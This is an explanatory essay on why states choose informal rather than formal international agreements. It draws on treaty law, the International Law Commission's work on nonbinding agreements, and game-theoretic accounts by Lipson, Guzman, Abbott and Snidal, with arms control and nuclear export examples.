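# Why states choose informal rather than formal international agreements

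## What makes an agreement informal

An informal international agreement is an understanding between states that they do not intend to be legally binding. It can be a negotiated text of many pages, a line in a joint statement, or only what two leaders told each other in a meeting. States make informal agreements about routine administrative business, and also about arms and security, where one might expect a treaty.

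In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed at a meeting in Shenzhen that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The two countries could have signed this important promise, but it appeared in no written statement.

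### How lawyers recognise a treaty

Article 2 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) gives the standard definition of a treaty as an agreement between states, in writing and "governed by international law", in one document or several, "whatever its particular designation". An agreement's title therefore does not determine whether it is a treaty. In 1994 the International Court of Justice decided that the minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain created rights and obligations. In 2002 it held Nigeria to two joint declarations with Cameroon about their boundary. In 2017, in a case between Somalia and Kenya, it treated a "memorandum of understanding" as a treaty.

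In 2025, Mathias Forteau reviewed court rulings on whether a document is binding. He reports on nonbinding agreements to the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that codifies international law. The courts used different words, but they essentially asked whether the text itself creates a right, an obligation or some other binding effect. A single obligation is enough to make the document a treaty.

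Whether a text has such an effect depends on what the states intended. In May 2026 the commission's drafting committee provisionally adopted a method for determining that intention, which its chair, Rolf Einar Fife (2026), set out in *Non-legally binding international agreements*. The reader looks for an express statement of intention. A clause that denies legal force is "normally sufficient", though other provisions, such as a procedure for settling disputes, can contradict it. If there is no express statement, the reader weighs the remaining signs together, because no single one is decisive. Sometimes the reader finds no common intention.

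Vocabulary is the most familiar sign of whether an agreement is informal. In a submission to the commission, the United States cites the treaty scholar Jeremy Hill, who observes that most states now use a fairly standard form and mandatory language when they mean to conclude a treaty. Some foreign ministries advise their negotiators on which words to use and which to avoid.

| Usual in a treaty | Usual in a nonbinding text |
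|---|---|
| shall | will, should, intend to |
| agree, undertake | decide, accept |
| parties | participants |
| rights, obligations | benefits, commitments |
| enter into force | come into operation |

A legal adviser reads "shall" as a duty and "will" as a declaration of plans, though the two words hardly differ in ordinary English. An entry-into-force clause also points towards a treaty. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, takes the phrase to reflect an understanding that the parties have adopted binding legal commitments.

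Registration, which happens after a text is finished, is another kind of evidence of whether an agreement is formal. Members of the United Nations must register their treaties with it. The states that adopted the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration on security and cooperation in Europe, specified that their text was not eligible for registration. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues point out in *The Concept of Legalization* (2000) that this signalled that international law did not govern the Act.

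Vague wording is a less reliable sign that an agreement is nonbinding. According to the US State Department's manual, undertakings in very general terms, with no criteria for performance, often indicate that the parties did not intend to be bound. But many clearly binding treaties are also vague. Oscar Schachter noted in *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* (1977) that agreements on friendship, trade and cultural cooperation often consist of broad common aims, and that the parties still regard them as binding. Strictly requiring definite terms would deprive many treaties of most of their legal effect.

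Lawyers disagree about whether an agreement is binding when there are no signs either way. According to Abbott and colleagues, lawyers assume that a significant agreement between states is binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. Some members of the drafting committee rejected that assumption in 2026, and they also rejected a presumption that a nonbinding clause always makes an agreement nonbinding. A government that wants no legal duty therefore takes a risk if it signs a text without saying whether it is binding.

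Governments disagree about whether to call nonbinding texts "agreements". The United States calls them "instruments" or "arrangements" instead. In the UN General Assembly's legal committee, nineteen delegations opposed the word "agreement" and fifteen accepted it or raised no objection. Forteau defended it on the ground that treaties are only one kind of agreement. One member of the commission said the dispute hardly arises in Chinese, Japanese or Korean, which have separate words for a meeting of minds and for a type of treaty.

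### From ratified treaty to tacit restraint

The most formal option is the ratified treaty. Negotiators agree on a text, each government obtains the approval its constitution requires, and ratification then establishes the state's consent at the international level. In US practice, an executive agreement is equally binding under international law, but the president concludes it without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs.

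A nonbinding joint text, such as a communiqué or a political declaration, has no legal force. The two sides may still have bargained over every word, and they end with a single wording that anyone can compare with their conduct. Parallel unilateral statements lack both legal force and a single wording. Each government announces its own restraint in its own terms and expects the other to match it. Either can later revise its statement without the other's consent, and if the two statements differ, no common text shows which one governs.

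In an oral understanding, such as the Shenzhen understanding, the two sides exchange promises but leave no agreed text, so outsiders depend on what the participants choose to report. Tacit restraint involves no promises. Each side holds back because the other does, and works out the limits by watching the other's behavior. Abbott and colleagues cite the Cold War spheres of influence, where treaties expressed some of the obligations but most were tacit, and there was little institutional framework to oversee them.

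This order ranks the forms by formality, which is a poor proxy for importance or reliability. States expect some binding "political treaties" to lapse in practice once interests change. A nonbinding declaration can also have exactly the same content as a treaty. For example, two governments can agree to cap a weapon at 500 units in either kind of document. The form they choose determines whether exceeding the cap would breach a legal obligation to the other government.

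### Obligation, precision and delegation

A single scale from formal to informal hides differences that matter later. Abbott and colleagues replaced it with three scales, which together they call "legalization". They define legalization by the features of the rules and deliberately leave out whether states obey them, so that researchers can ask whether more legalized agreements produce more compliance.

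Obligation is the extent to which a commitment legally binds states. As a general principle, states must perform their treaties in good faith, even if their domestic law conflicts with them or their preferences change. A state that breaches a treaty is legally responsible, and the injured state can claim reparation. If it gets none, it can take proportionate countermeasures, such as withdrawing an equivalent trade concession. In a dispute, the parties must also debate the treaty's text, purpose and exceptions rather than argue purely from interest or power. Under a nonbinding text, a disappointed state can still protest and retaliate politically, but it has no legal claim.

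Even treaties vary in how strictly they bind their parties. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if, in its own judgment, "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The articles of the International Monetary Fund require members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies.

Precision is the extent to which a rule leaves no doubt about what it requires. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is more precise than "do not drive recklessly." Imprecise standards can work in domestic law because courts decide what they require case by case. Few such courts exist between states, so governments usually interpret for themselves the vague rules that are supposed to restrain them. A vague rule can still be stricter than a precise one. If drivers normally travel at 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour less than usual, a "drive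 slowly" sign will slow them down more than a speed limit of 55.

Delegation is the extent to which states give third parties authority to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes or make further rules. At the low end, the parties bargain among themselves. Mediation, nonbinding arbitration and binding arbitration lie in between. At the high end, a court issues judgments that bind the parties, and private persons can bring cases to it directly.

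If each dimension is either high or low, eight combinations are possible, and the ozone agreements show that an agreement can be high on one dimension and low on another. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985) is a binding treaty, but most of its substantive commitments are general exhortations. The Montreal Protocol, adopted two years later, added precise and elaborate rules but still delegated little authority. Agenda 21, the programme that governments adopted at the 1992 Rio conference on environment and development, is highly elaborate but not binding. In practice, however, states almost never give a court or court-like body real authority over commitments that are not legally binding.

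Abbott and colleagues place three well-known agreements on the scales.

| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property (TRIPS) | High | High | High |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | High | High | Almost none |
| Helsinki Final Act (1975) | None intended | Moderate | Little |

TRIPS scored high throughout in 2000 because it is a detailed, binding treaty within the World Trade Organization, whose panels and appellate tribunal had authority to rule on disputes under it. The tribunal lost its quorum in December 2019, which shows that delegation can shrink without any change to a treaty's text.

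The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Precision is high because a government can tell fairly easily whether a test falls under the ban. Obligation is high too, although the treaty contains the withdrawal clause that later arms control agreements copied. But no court or agency rules on violations, so a party that suspects another has to make the accusation and decide what to do next itself.

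The Helsinki Final Act scores differently on obligation and precision because the states that drafted it ruled out legal force but still made fairly specific commitments. Abbott and colleagues describe it as moderately precise in their discussion but score its precision as "high" in a table that allows only two values. The scores are judgments, and Abbott and colleagues concede that these dimensions cannot be fully measured.

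The three scales also explain why "informal", "soft" and "unwritten" are not synonyms. An agreement is informal if the states did not intend it to create law. It is soft if it is weak on at least one of the three scales, so every informal agreement is soft, but so are many treaties. The test ban, for example, is binding law but is softer than TRIPS because it delegates almost nothing. Abbott and colleagues acknowledge that many commitments lawyers consider binding are soft under their definition.

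"Unwritten" describes only an agreement's medium. The Helsinki Final Act, for example, is written but informal. Binding unwritten agreements are rare, but they exist. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an oral assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, had given a Danish diplomat in 1919. Fife also reports the drafting committee's view that an unwritten agreement may be binding or nonbinding, although the committee limited its own project to written texts. If two leaders don't put their agreement in writing, a legal claim against them is harder to prove, but that alone does not rule one out.

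### The puzzle

No police force enforces international law. The UN Security Council has occasionally imposed penalties, as when it subjected Iraq to inspections, weapons destruction and compensation payments. More often the injured state must rely on its own countermeasures, and it can also use many of these, such as suspending aid or ending its own restraint, when another state breaks an informal promise.

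Governments act as if the choice of form matters, and employ lawyers to replace "shall" with "will". Abbott and colleagues acknowledged in 2000 that researchers had yet to establish whether binding form makes much difference to states' conduct where no third party has authority. They took the care states put into wording as a sign that states believe it does, but this belief is only indirect evidence that form affects conduct.

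The law professor Oona Hathaway, in *Nonbinding International Agreements*, lists several reasonable grounds on which a negotiator might want a binding text even when legal enforcement is unlikely. A breach can damage the violator's reputation and bring reciprocal penalties. A government that accepts binding form signals that it is serious. A state that must make a large commitment up front has more reason to expect its partner to perform later if the agreement is binding.

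These advantages ought to appeal most to states that distrust each other, since they cannot rely on goodwill. A binding promise would still be worth having even if it were only slightly more believable than an informal one. The political scientist Charles Lipson argued in 1991 that the added credibility has drawbacks, and later writers have proposed others. Any such account has to explain why, when enforcement is weak and every bit of credibility counts, a state would decline a tool that makes both its own and its rival's promises more believable.

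## What a treaty adds to a promise, and what it costs

Lipson (1991) argues in *Why are some international agreements informal?* that states, by long-standing convention, use treaties to make their promises more credible. A state that signs a treaty openly stakes its national reputation on keeping its promises. An informal agreement has a more ambiguous status, and its promises are less visible and more equivocal.

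Lipson argues that governments often want the ambiguity of an informal agreement. They choose informality to avoid a formal, visible pledge and the political obstacles of ratification, to act quickly and quietly, and to keep room to modify or even renounce what they agreed. The United States and the Soviet Union settled even a matter as grave as the Cuban missile crisis informally. Avoiding the pledge is the hardest of these motives to understand, because the pledge is what persuades the other side.

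### Reputation as collateral

When a state breaks a promise, its later promises become less believable, and its partners offer less in return for them or refuse to deal with it at all. Guzman (2003), in *The Design of International Agreements*, compares reputation to collateral on a loan. A state with a good record can get more in exchange for its promises because it has a reputation to lose. It stakes more of that reputation on a treaty, the most solemn promise a state can make, than on a joint statement with the same terms.

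Reputation matters most to a state that expects to make more agreements. According to Lipson, nineteenth-century governments that had defaulted on foreign loans moved to settle their old debts when they hoped to borrow again. He also describes how the United States tried to repair its reputation within NATO in the late 1970s. The Carter administration had supported deploying neutron bombs, then opposed it after European leaders had publicly backed the weapons and suffered considerable political damage for doing so. The administration then proposed new Pershing II missiles for Europe, and both it and the Reagan administration kept to that plan despite growing protests.

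A state with a poor record risks little by signing another treaty, so other states won't trust its signature without close monitoring or some other security. Lipson's example is the pact between Stalin and Hitler, which was useful to both because each gained immediately from dividing Eastern Europe and neither had to rely on the other's promises about the future.

### When mutual restraint pays

The theory of repeated games shows when a stake of this kind changes a state's decision. Suppose two rivals choose every year whether to restrain their weapons programmes or cheat. A state receives T in a year when it cheats alone, R when both show restraint and P when both cheat, where T > R > P. A state that shows restraint while its rival cheats does worst. If the game lasted only one year, each state would do better by cheating, whatever the other did.

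States have a reason not to cheat when they face the same choice every year. Suppose each state complies until the other cheats, and then cheats every year after that. Whether a state cheats now depends on how much it cares about the future, which the discount factor d measures on a scale from 0 to 1. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 today.

A state that always restrains receives R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A state that cheats receives T this year and P in every later year, which adds up to T + dP/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good as cheating if

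R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) and rearranging gives the condition

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.50. Two states that value next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's can therefore restrain each other without a treaty, as long as each expects that cheating will end the other's restraint.

A treaty adds a violation cost c in the year a state cheats, which lowers the payoff from cheating alone to T − c. If c is 1, that payoff falls from 5 to 4 and the threshold to 1/3. If c is 2, cheating brings no immediate gain, and even a state that cares nothing about the future will restrain itself. For simplicity, the table assumes that breaking an informal promise has no penalty except the loss of the rival's future restraint.

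| Discount factor | Always restrain | Cheat on an informal promise | Cheat on a treaty (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 6.50 | 5.50 |
| 0.4 | 5.00 | 5.67 | 4.67 |
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 4.25 |

A treaty changes the state's behavior only between 0.33 and 0.50. At 0.6 the state restrains itself under either form, at 0.4 it would cheat on an informal promise but not on a treaty, and at 0.2 it would cheat on both.

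The condition assumes that each state immediately sees what the other has done. If a rival needs several years to discover a violation, the cheater collects T for longer, and restraint becomes harder to sustain under either form of agreement. Uncertainty about future benefits also makes restraint harder to sustain because, as Lipson notes, it reduces what those benefits are worth today.

Reputation also has limited influence. Lipson argues that when war would bring heavy losses, states decide mainly by what they immediately stand to gain or lose, whatever their alliance treaties require, so their allies hesitate to rely on even formal commitments. A treaty deters violation only if the harm a state would suffer by breaking it is large relative to the temptation, and that harm does not automatically grow when the stakes rise.

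### Sanctions that nobody collects

So far the calculation favours treaties, since a higher violation cost, c, never makes restraint less likely. Yet states that want their agreements to work do not make c as large as they can. Guzman's explanation starts from the cases in the bottom row of the table, where the treaty leaves the violator 1 worse off and gives its rival nothing.

By contrast, a company that breaks a private contract usually pays damages to the other company. The threat of damages encourages both to perform, but the payment does not reduce their combined wealth, because one gains what the other loses. They can therefore make their contract enforceable without worrying that enforcement will destroy part of what they hoped to gain.

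States hardly ever agree to pay each other damages for breaking an agreement. Instead, the violator loses reputation or suffers retaliation. Guzman imagines that Russia breaks an agreement with the United States to reduce nuclear stockpiles. Other governments then trust Russia less, but the United States does not receive the trust that Russia has lost. Retaliation can even hurt the state that carries it out. Under World Trade Organization rules, for example, an injured member may withdraw trade concessions from a violator, but the new barriers harm both economies.

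Enforcement under private law can also waste wealth. Lipson cites a study which estimated that a court fight between the oil companies Texaco and Pennzoil reduced their combined wealth by about $3 billion, roughly two-thirds of which they regained after the final settlement. Guzman deliberately sets such legal costs aside, because his argument requires only that enforcement between states wastes a larger share of what the violator loses than private enforcement does.

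Two governments choosing between a treaty and an informal agreement have to consider three possibilities. They may both comply under either form, in which case a treaty makes no difference. They may comply only because the agreement is a treaty, in which case the treaty benefits them. Or one of them may violate even a treaty, in which case together they lose more than they would have under an informal agreement. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, call this explanation for choosing informal agreements "loss avoidance". They use "soft law" more narrowly than Abbott and colleagues, for commitments that are not legally binding.

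An example with invented numbers shows how the choice between soft and hard law can change. Suppose that a violation does joint harm of 10, and that the resulting sanctions waste another 1 under soft law or 8 under hard law. Suppose also that the probability of a violation under soft law is 0.30.

| Form | Probability of violation | Expected harm | Expected waste | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
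| Soft law | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Hard law that deters few violations | 0.20 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Hard law that deters many violations | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

If hard law reduces the probability of a violation to 0.20, it prevents 1.0 of expected harm but adds 1.3 of waste, so the two states prefer soft law. If it reduces the probability to 0.10, it prevents 2.0 of harm and adds only 0.5 of waste, so they prefer hard law. The two forms are equally good at about 0.18. A treaty that makes a promise only slightly more believable may therefore be worse than no treaty, because the states must also count the waste from the violations it fails to prevent.

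The same reasoning applies to courts and inspections. Guzman gives the example of a clause that lets a tribunal rule on violations, assuming for simplicity that if one state violates the agreement, the other does too. Each state earns 5 if both comply and nothing if both violate. Without the clause, the probability of compliance is 50 percent, so each state expects 2.5. With the clause, a violator suffers a reputational loss of 2. If the clause raises the probability of compliance to 60 percent, each state expects only 2.2 and both prefer to leave it out. If it raises the probability to 70 percent, each expects 2.9 and both want it.

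On Guzman and Meyer's account, a government may avoid a treaty even if it is indifferent to risk and intends to keep its promise. Guzman's account thus differs from the common claim that states choose soft law because they are cautious and want a way out. An easy exit for one state is also an easy exit for its partner, which exposes the first state to risk. Guzman and Meyer add that a state has thousands of legal commitments, which spread its risk much as a diversified portfolio does for an investor.

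The argument depends on who benefits from punishment. Guzman concedes that a leader may win political support by retaliating, even though this harms the country. Leaders then see less waste in punishment, so hard law has a smaller drawback for them.

Guzman's reason for avoiding a treaty is probably weaker between rivals than between partners. He assumes that negotiators try to maximise the combined gains of both states, but realists such as Joseph Grieco, whom Lipson cites, think that states mostly compete for relative advantage. A government competing in this way might welcome damage to a rival's reputation even if it gained no trust itself, which would make sanctions less wasteful from its point of view.

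His draft also predicts that states will use treaties, tribunals and monitoring more in multilateral agreements than in bilateral ones, and more where stakes are low and violations unlikely. An arms agreement between two hostile powers should therefore usually be informal, since it is bilateral, has high stakes and may well tempt one side to cheat. Washington and Moscow nevertheless signed several arms control treaties, so these features alone do not determine the choice.

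### Agreements that enforce themselves

Some agreements need little enforcement because nobody gains by breaking them. Game theorists call these situations coordination games. Drivers, for example, don't much care which side of the road they use, as long as everyone uses the same one. Once they have a focal point, a solution that each expects the others to choose, they have no reason to depart from it.

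Guzman and Meyer cite a nonbinding memorandum in which twenty-seven maritime authorities harmonised their inspections of ships in port. Competition regulators also use nonbinding memoranda to arrange how they will share information. In these cases, the consequences of a violation do not affect compliance, and states can choose whether to make the agreement binding on the basis of small conveniences. For example, specialist officials can often conclude a memorandum without the clearances that a binding agreement requires.

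A treaty may still be useful if governments are unsure whether one of them would gain by cheating, now or later, because a binding text offers some protection against that. This explanation for soft law is convincing for ship inspections but less so for weapons, since a state may gain an advantage by secretly building more of them.

Reciprocity can also sustain an agreement when cheating is tempting. Each side complies because its own violation would end the other's compliance, as in the repeated game. The United States and Canada have managed their shared waters under a treaty of 1909, and Guzman and Meyer attribute its success to this threat. They point out that reciprocity works just as well with a treaty as without one. Reciprocity can therefore explain why states don't need a treaty, but it gives them no reason to reject the extra assurance a treaty provides.

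The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II) shows how states can rely on reciprocity after a treaty fails. President Carter signed it with the Soviet Union in 1979 but stopped seeking Senate approval after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. President Reagan criticised the text and refused to pursue ratification. He nevertheless declared in 1982 that the United States would not undercut existing strategic arms agreements "so long as the Soviet Union shows equal restraint".

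Both countries followed SALT II's rules for several years, according to Guzman and Meyer, though Lipson records that each accused the other of violations. In late 1986 the United States exceeded the limits on strategic weapons by deploying another bomber with cruise missiles, which it defended as a response to Soviet violations. The earlier restraint lasted without ratification, so ratification was not essential to it. The case is weaker evidence about promises that governments never write down, because negotiators had already produced a detailed text that they expected to be binding.

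Guzman and Meyer offer two more explanations. The first is that soft law lets leading states change outdated rules by openly departing from them. The second is that states that want detailed rules can agree on a vague treaty and leave an international tribunal to fill it in through its rulings, which Guzman and Meyer call "international common law". In 1986, for example, the International Court of Justice ruled in a case between Nicaragua and the United States that a state may join in defending an ally only after an armed attack on that ally. The ruling bound only those two countries, but it influenced how every government understands the law of self-defence. The second explanation shows why governments create courts whose opinions mostly do not bind them, but it does little to explain why two leaders would choose an oral understanding.

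### What the choice of form reveals

A treaty may also help a government judge whether its partner is sincere. A partner that means to keep its promise does not expect to suffer the loss that comes from breaking the treaty, so a larger loss hardly deters it from signing. But a partner that plans to cheat will sign only if it would gain more by cheating than it would lose by breaking the treaty. If it would gain 2 and lose 3, it will refuse to sign, so a signature identifies a serious partner. If it would lose only 1, both kinds of partner will sign and the government learns nothing from the signature.

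Ratification can also send a signal through the effort it takes. A president who spends months persuading a reluctant legislature shows that the agreement is worth the trouble. Guzman and Meyer mention this benefit, citing the political scientist Lisa Martin, but they also explain that ratification reveals little about many governments, because the legislature is seldom a serious obstacle for them. An authoritarian government is unlikely to face a legislature that can block a treaty. In a parliamentary system on the British model, the executive normally controls parliament, so approval is usually a formality. Even a US president can often avoid the Senate by concluding an executive agreement.

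The strength of the signal also depends on whose reputation a violation would damage. Lipson's point about poor reputations implies that a state others already distrust loses little by breaking another treaty. Guzman and Meyer note that scholars have not settled whether a reputation for compliance belongs to a state or to the government in office. If it belongs to the government, a treaty may be good evidence that the leader who signed it will comply but very weak evidence that the next one will.

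Guzman argues that two sincere governments may choose an informal agreement because both foresee that a crisis or a change in domestic politics could force one of them to break it, and they want to limit the damage from a breach. He therefore rejects the inference that a government proposing an informal agreement is admitting that it might cheat, which would follow if treaties were purely signals of good faith. An observer cannot tell from the informal form alone whether the parties lack commitment or only want to limit that damage.

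### Legal form, depth and review

Negotiators can change the terms of an agreement as well as whether it is binding, but the comparisons so far have held the terms constant. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, distinguishes an agreement's legal form from its substance and from its structure for monitoring compliance and responding to violations.

The main question about substance is depth, meaning how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Depth and review are matters of degree, but Raustiala holds that legal form is not, because an agreement is either binding or not. Guzman and Meyer disagree, describing a continuum from full treaties to purely political positions. They find the years of compliance with the unratified SALT II hard to place on either side of a sharp line.

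A legally binding treaty can still be shallow. In 2002 the United States and Russia signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, which the White House described as a legally binding text codifying cuts that presidents Bush and Putin had already announced. The cuts may have been large, but the treaty was shallow to the extent that both countries would have made them anyway. Review of compliance also varies widely. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, observes that some institutions monitor states intrusively, while others rely on governments' own reports or do not monitor states at all.

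Negotiators can trade these features against one another. A government may accept a demanding target only if the text is nonbinding, or a binding text only if the target is easy. For this reason, Guzman and Meyer agree with Raustiala that soft law will often change behavior more than hard law. A treaty would have more effect than a nonbinding agreement with the same terms, but the terms are seldom the same, because a state can obtain larger concessions by giving up legal force.

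Guzman's own theory leads to a similar trade-off. He imagines that the United States and India agree to promote the use of Indian staff for American companies' telephone support. The best terms would bring the two countries a joint benefit of 100, but there is a 50 percent chance that domestic opposition will lead the United States to break its promise, with a reputational loss of 30. The expected value of the agreement is therefore 85. Weaker terms would bring only 95 but reduce the chance of a violation to 10 percent. Their expected value is 92, so the two governments choose them. A state that fears the consequences of violating a treaty can therefore sign a less demanding treaty instead of an informal agreement, and Guzman's model does not show in general which it will prefer.

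Demanding pledges may accomplish more than weak treaties, but governments still sign many treaties. Raustiala suggests that they do so because domestic groups want treaties. Raustiala (2008), in *Raustiala on How International Law Works*, finds some support for this in the fact that soft law seems most common in technical fields, where such groups have little presence. He also sees a weakness in the argument, which assumes that these groups do not understand international law very well. Guzman and Meyer share this doubt, because groups that lobby on one agreement after another should eventually notice if a nonbinding text would serve them better.

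### Whether binding form changes behavior

All these accounts assume that a treaty has more influence on states than an informal promise on the same terms. Guzman says he takes this as given. The assumption is hard to test because states choose which agreements to sign and what form to give them.

In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that it is reasonable to assume that states tend to comply with their agreements, although they considered the general level of compliance impossible to verify empirically. They also argued that many violations are not deliberate attempts to gain an advantage. If so, larger sanctions would prevent fewer violations than the repeated game implies. In Guzman's terms, states would often accept hard law's larger sanctions without getting more compliance in return.

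George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996, in an article that Simmons and Steinberg (2006) reprint in *International Law and International Relations*. They accepted that states generally comply with treaties and that this has required little enforcement. But they argued that compliance is often high because states write treaties that require little more of them than they would have done anyway. Suppose two countries sign a treaty limiting each to 500 missiles when neither had planned to build more than 480. Both will comply without changing their plans. Downs and his co-authors found that self-interest and enforcement matter a good deal where violations do occur and the choice of undemanding treaties has less effect on compliance.

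The way states choose between treaties and informal agreements also distorts any simple comparison of how well the two work. If states sign treaties mostly when violations are unlikely, as Guzman predicts, they will break treaties less often even if the form has no effect. If states instead save treaties for cases where the temptation to cheat is strongest, treaties will look less effective than they are. A fair test would compare treaties with informal agreements that were equally demanding and equally tempting to break. Such pairs must be rare, since both factors help determine which form states choose.

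For a long time, researchers did little to test these theories. Koremenos (2011) noted that she knew of no systematic test of Lipson's insights about informality. In *What's left out and why?* she proposed using a statistical model to predict which agreements should contain provisions for punishment, given the problem the states face, and then examining the agreements that lack them anyway. In these cases, states may have left punishment to informal means. This design can show where states avoid formal punishment, but not whether they would have behaved differently with it.

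Counts of tribunal clauses offer a more limited test of Guzman's theory. In a survey of 100 treaties, he found that only 20 provided for dispute resolution. Twelve of these were bilateral investment treaties, which typically require a government to compensate foreign investors whose property it has taken. This fits his argument quite well, because compensation transfers money instead of destroying value. States seem more willing to accept a tribunal when somebody receives what the loser pays. But the survey does not show that this is why they accepted one, and investors may simply have demanded an enforceable right.

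Koremenos (2020), in *The Continent of International Law*, found more such clauses in a random sample of agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series on economics, the environment, human rights and security. About half provided for dispute resolution, including less than a third of the environmental agreements and about twice that share of the human rights agreements. The human rights figure makes sense if tribunals make up for weak reciprocity. As Guzman and Meyer point out, a government is unlikely to mistreat its own citizens because another government has mistreated its own. But they think reciprocity is also weak in large environmental agreements, and Koremenos found fewer of these clauses in environmental agreements. Both samples include only binding agreements, so they can't show why governments chose informal ones in other cases or whether they kept those promises less often.

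## Flexibility when the future is uncertain

A government that accepts an arms limit today does not know which weapons its rivals will have in ten years. If conditions change, it must either keep a limit that now harms it or face the consequences of breaking a solemn promise. The pledge that made the treaty believable also makes it harder to abandon. Many writers therefore argue that states use informal agreements to leave themselves room to change course.

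### Why states soften their commitments

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, explain what states gain from hard law before asking why they so often choose softer agreements. A government cannot easily reinterpret a precise rule to suit itself, and violating a legal agreement may damage its reputation well beyond that agreement. In the nineteenth century, the United States tried to distinguish its treaties with Native American tribes, which it frequently violated, from its agreements with European countries. Abbott and Snidal infer from this that the violations would otherwise have hurt its reputation in all its legal agreements.

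Hard law also saves work later, because a tribunal can fill gaps in the text without a new negotiation. But making the agreement involves contracting costs and sovereignty costs. Contracting costs are the time and effort of reaching the agreement, because negotiators have to imagine future cases and argue over words that will bind their governments for years. Sovereignty costs are the freedom of action that a state gives up. They range from changing one policy to giving an outside body authority over how a government treats its own citizens. They are often high in military matters, where a mistake can threaten a state's survival. The sovereignty costs of giving authority to a court are hard to estimate in advance, since the court may rule in ways that no party expected.

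States can reduce both costs by weakening obligation, precision or delegation. This also helps them compromise, for example by replacing a fixed number of missiles with a general duty to "limit" them.

Abbott and Snidal use decision theory to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about the future. When states know the possible outcomes and roughly how likely each one is, they can write a precise treaty that provides for each outcome or sets a date for renegotiation, and cautious states have good reason to do so. When states know the outcomes but not the odds, a government that dislikes this ambiguity judges each option by the worst odds it considers possible. Abbott and Snidal point out that such a government would prefer an incomplete agreement even if writing a complete one took no effort.

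Soft law also lets states learn before they commit further. The ozone convention, for example, mainly committed governments to research, and by the time of the Montreal Protocol they knew enough to agree on restrictions. Soft commitments can also have effects that states don't expect. The Soviet Union accepted human rights language in the Helsinki Final Act, and dissidents in Eastern Europe later used it against their governments. According to Abbott and Snidal, American negotiators and the American public also underestimated the Act's long-term significance.

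Abbott and Snidal count weak treaties such as the ozone convention as soft law, so much of their argument is about why states write weak treaties, and less of it is about why states would avoid a treaty altogether.

### Changing a rule by openly departing from it

Guzman and Meyer's "delegation theory" applies specifically to nonbinding agreements. They use "delegation" to mean that states leave future changes in a rule to whichever of them is best placed to lead, rather than to a court.

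Amending most international agreements requires unanimous consent, so a single member can block a change that would benefit the group, or demand a concession for its vote. A state can get round this by publicly departing from one of the agreement's rules and inviting the others to follow, which Guzman and Meyer call a "unilateral amendment".

A state that breaks an old rule because it wants a new one does so openly and hopes its partners will change their behavior too, whereas an ordinary cheat hides the violation and hopes they will keep complying. The state seeking a new rule still loses some reputation, but it loses less if the old rule was nonbinding.

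Informality makes both useful revisions and cheating easier. Guzman and Meyer argue that states should accept this trade-off if they doubt both that today's rule will suit future conditions and that they could renegotiate it. They also need one state, or a small group of like-minded states, whose new rule the others would adopt, because cooperation could collapse if several states announced different rules at once.

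Guzman and Meyer argue that informal agreements offer flexibility because states face milder consequences for ignoring them. They reject Lipson's 1991 claim that such agreements are easier to amend. If 45 governments must decide unanimously, amending even a nonbinding text takes all 45 votes.

Their main example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had 45 members at the time and publishes nonbinding guidelines on nuclear exports. Governments created the group after India's nuclear explosion of 1974, and its guidelines ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India, which had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By 2005 the United States had come to see India as a stable democracy and a promising market. It negotiated a nuclear cooperation deal with India without going to the group first, and in December 2006 Congress changed American law to permit the trade. Several members of the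 group objected strongly, but the group agreed to allow the trade in September 2008.

The example only partly fits the theory. The group took a formal decision by consensus before trade under the deal began, so the United States still needed every member's consent, although its unilateral deal put pressure on the others. Guzman and Meyer also concede that such pressure can leave the others worse off. If a powerful state credibly refuses to return to the old rule, its partners must choose between the new rule and no cooperation.

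This mechanism is much less useful to two rivals. Each needs only the other's consent, and neither is likely to accept the other as its leader. If one announces a looser limit on its missiles, the other will probably announce a limit of its own choosing.

### When an informal agreement beats a rigid treaty

A small calculation shows how much uncertainty makes an informal agreement attractive. Suppose a state is considering a limit on a new weapon. The limit is worth 4 to the state if present conditions hold and −6 if they change, perhaps because a third country builds the weapon. The probability of such a change is p.

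Under a rigid treaty the state keeps the limit whatever happens, so it expects

4(1 − p) − 6p = 4 − 10p.

Under an informal agreement the state drops the limit when conditions change, and receives 0 instead of losing 6. But breaking an informal promise is cheap, so the agreement will sometimes collapse even though conditions are good and both sides would have gained by keeping it. If it survives good conditions 70 percent of the time, the state expects

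0.7 × 4(1 − p) = 2.8(1 − p).

The treaty is better if 4 − 10p > 2.8 − 2.8p, which simplifies to p < 1/6. A state should therefore prefer the informal agreement if it thinks the chance of a harmful change is above about 17 percent.

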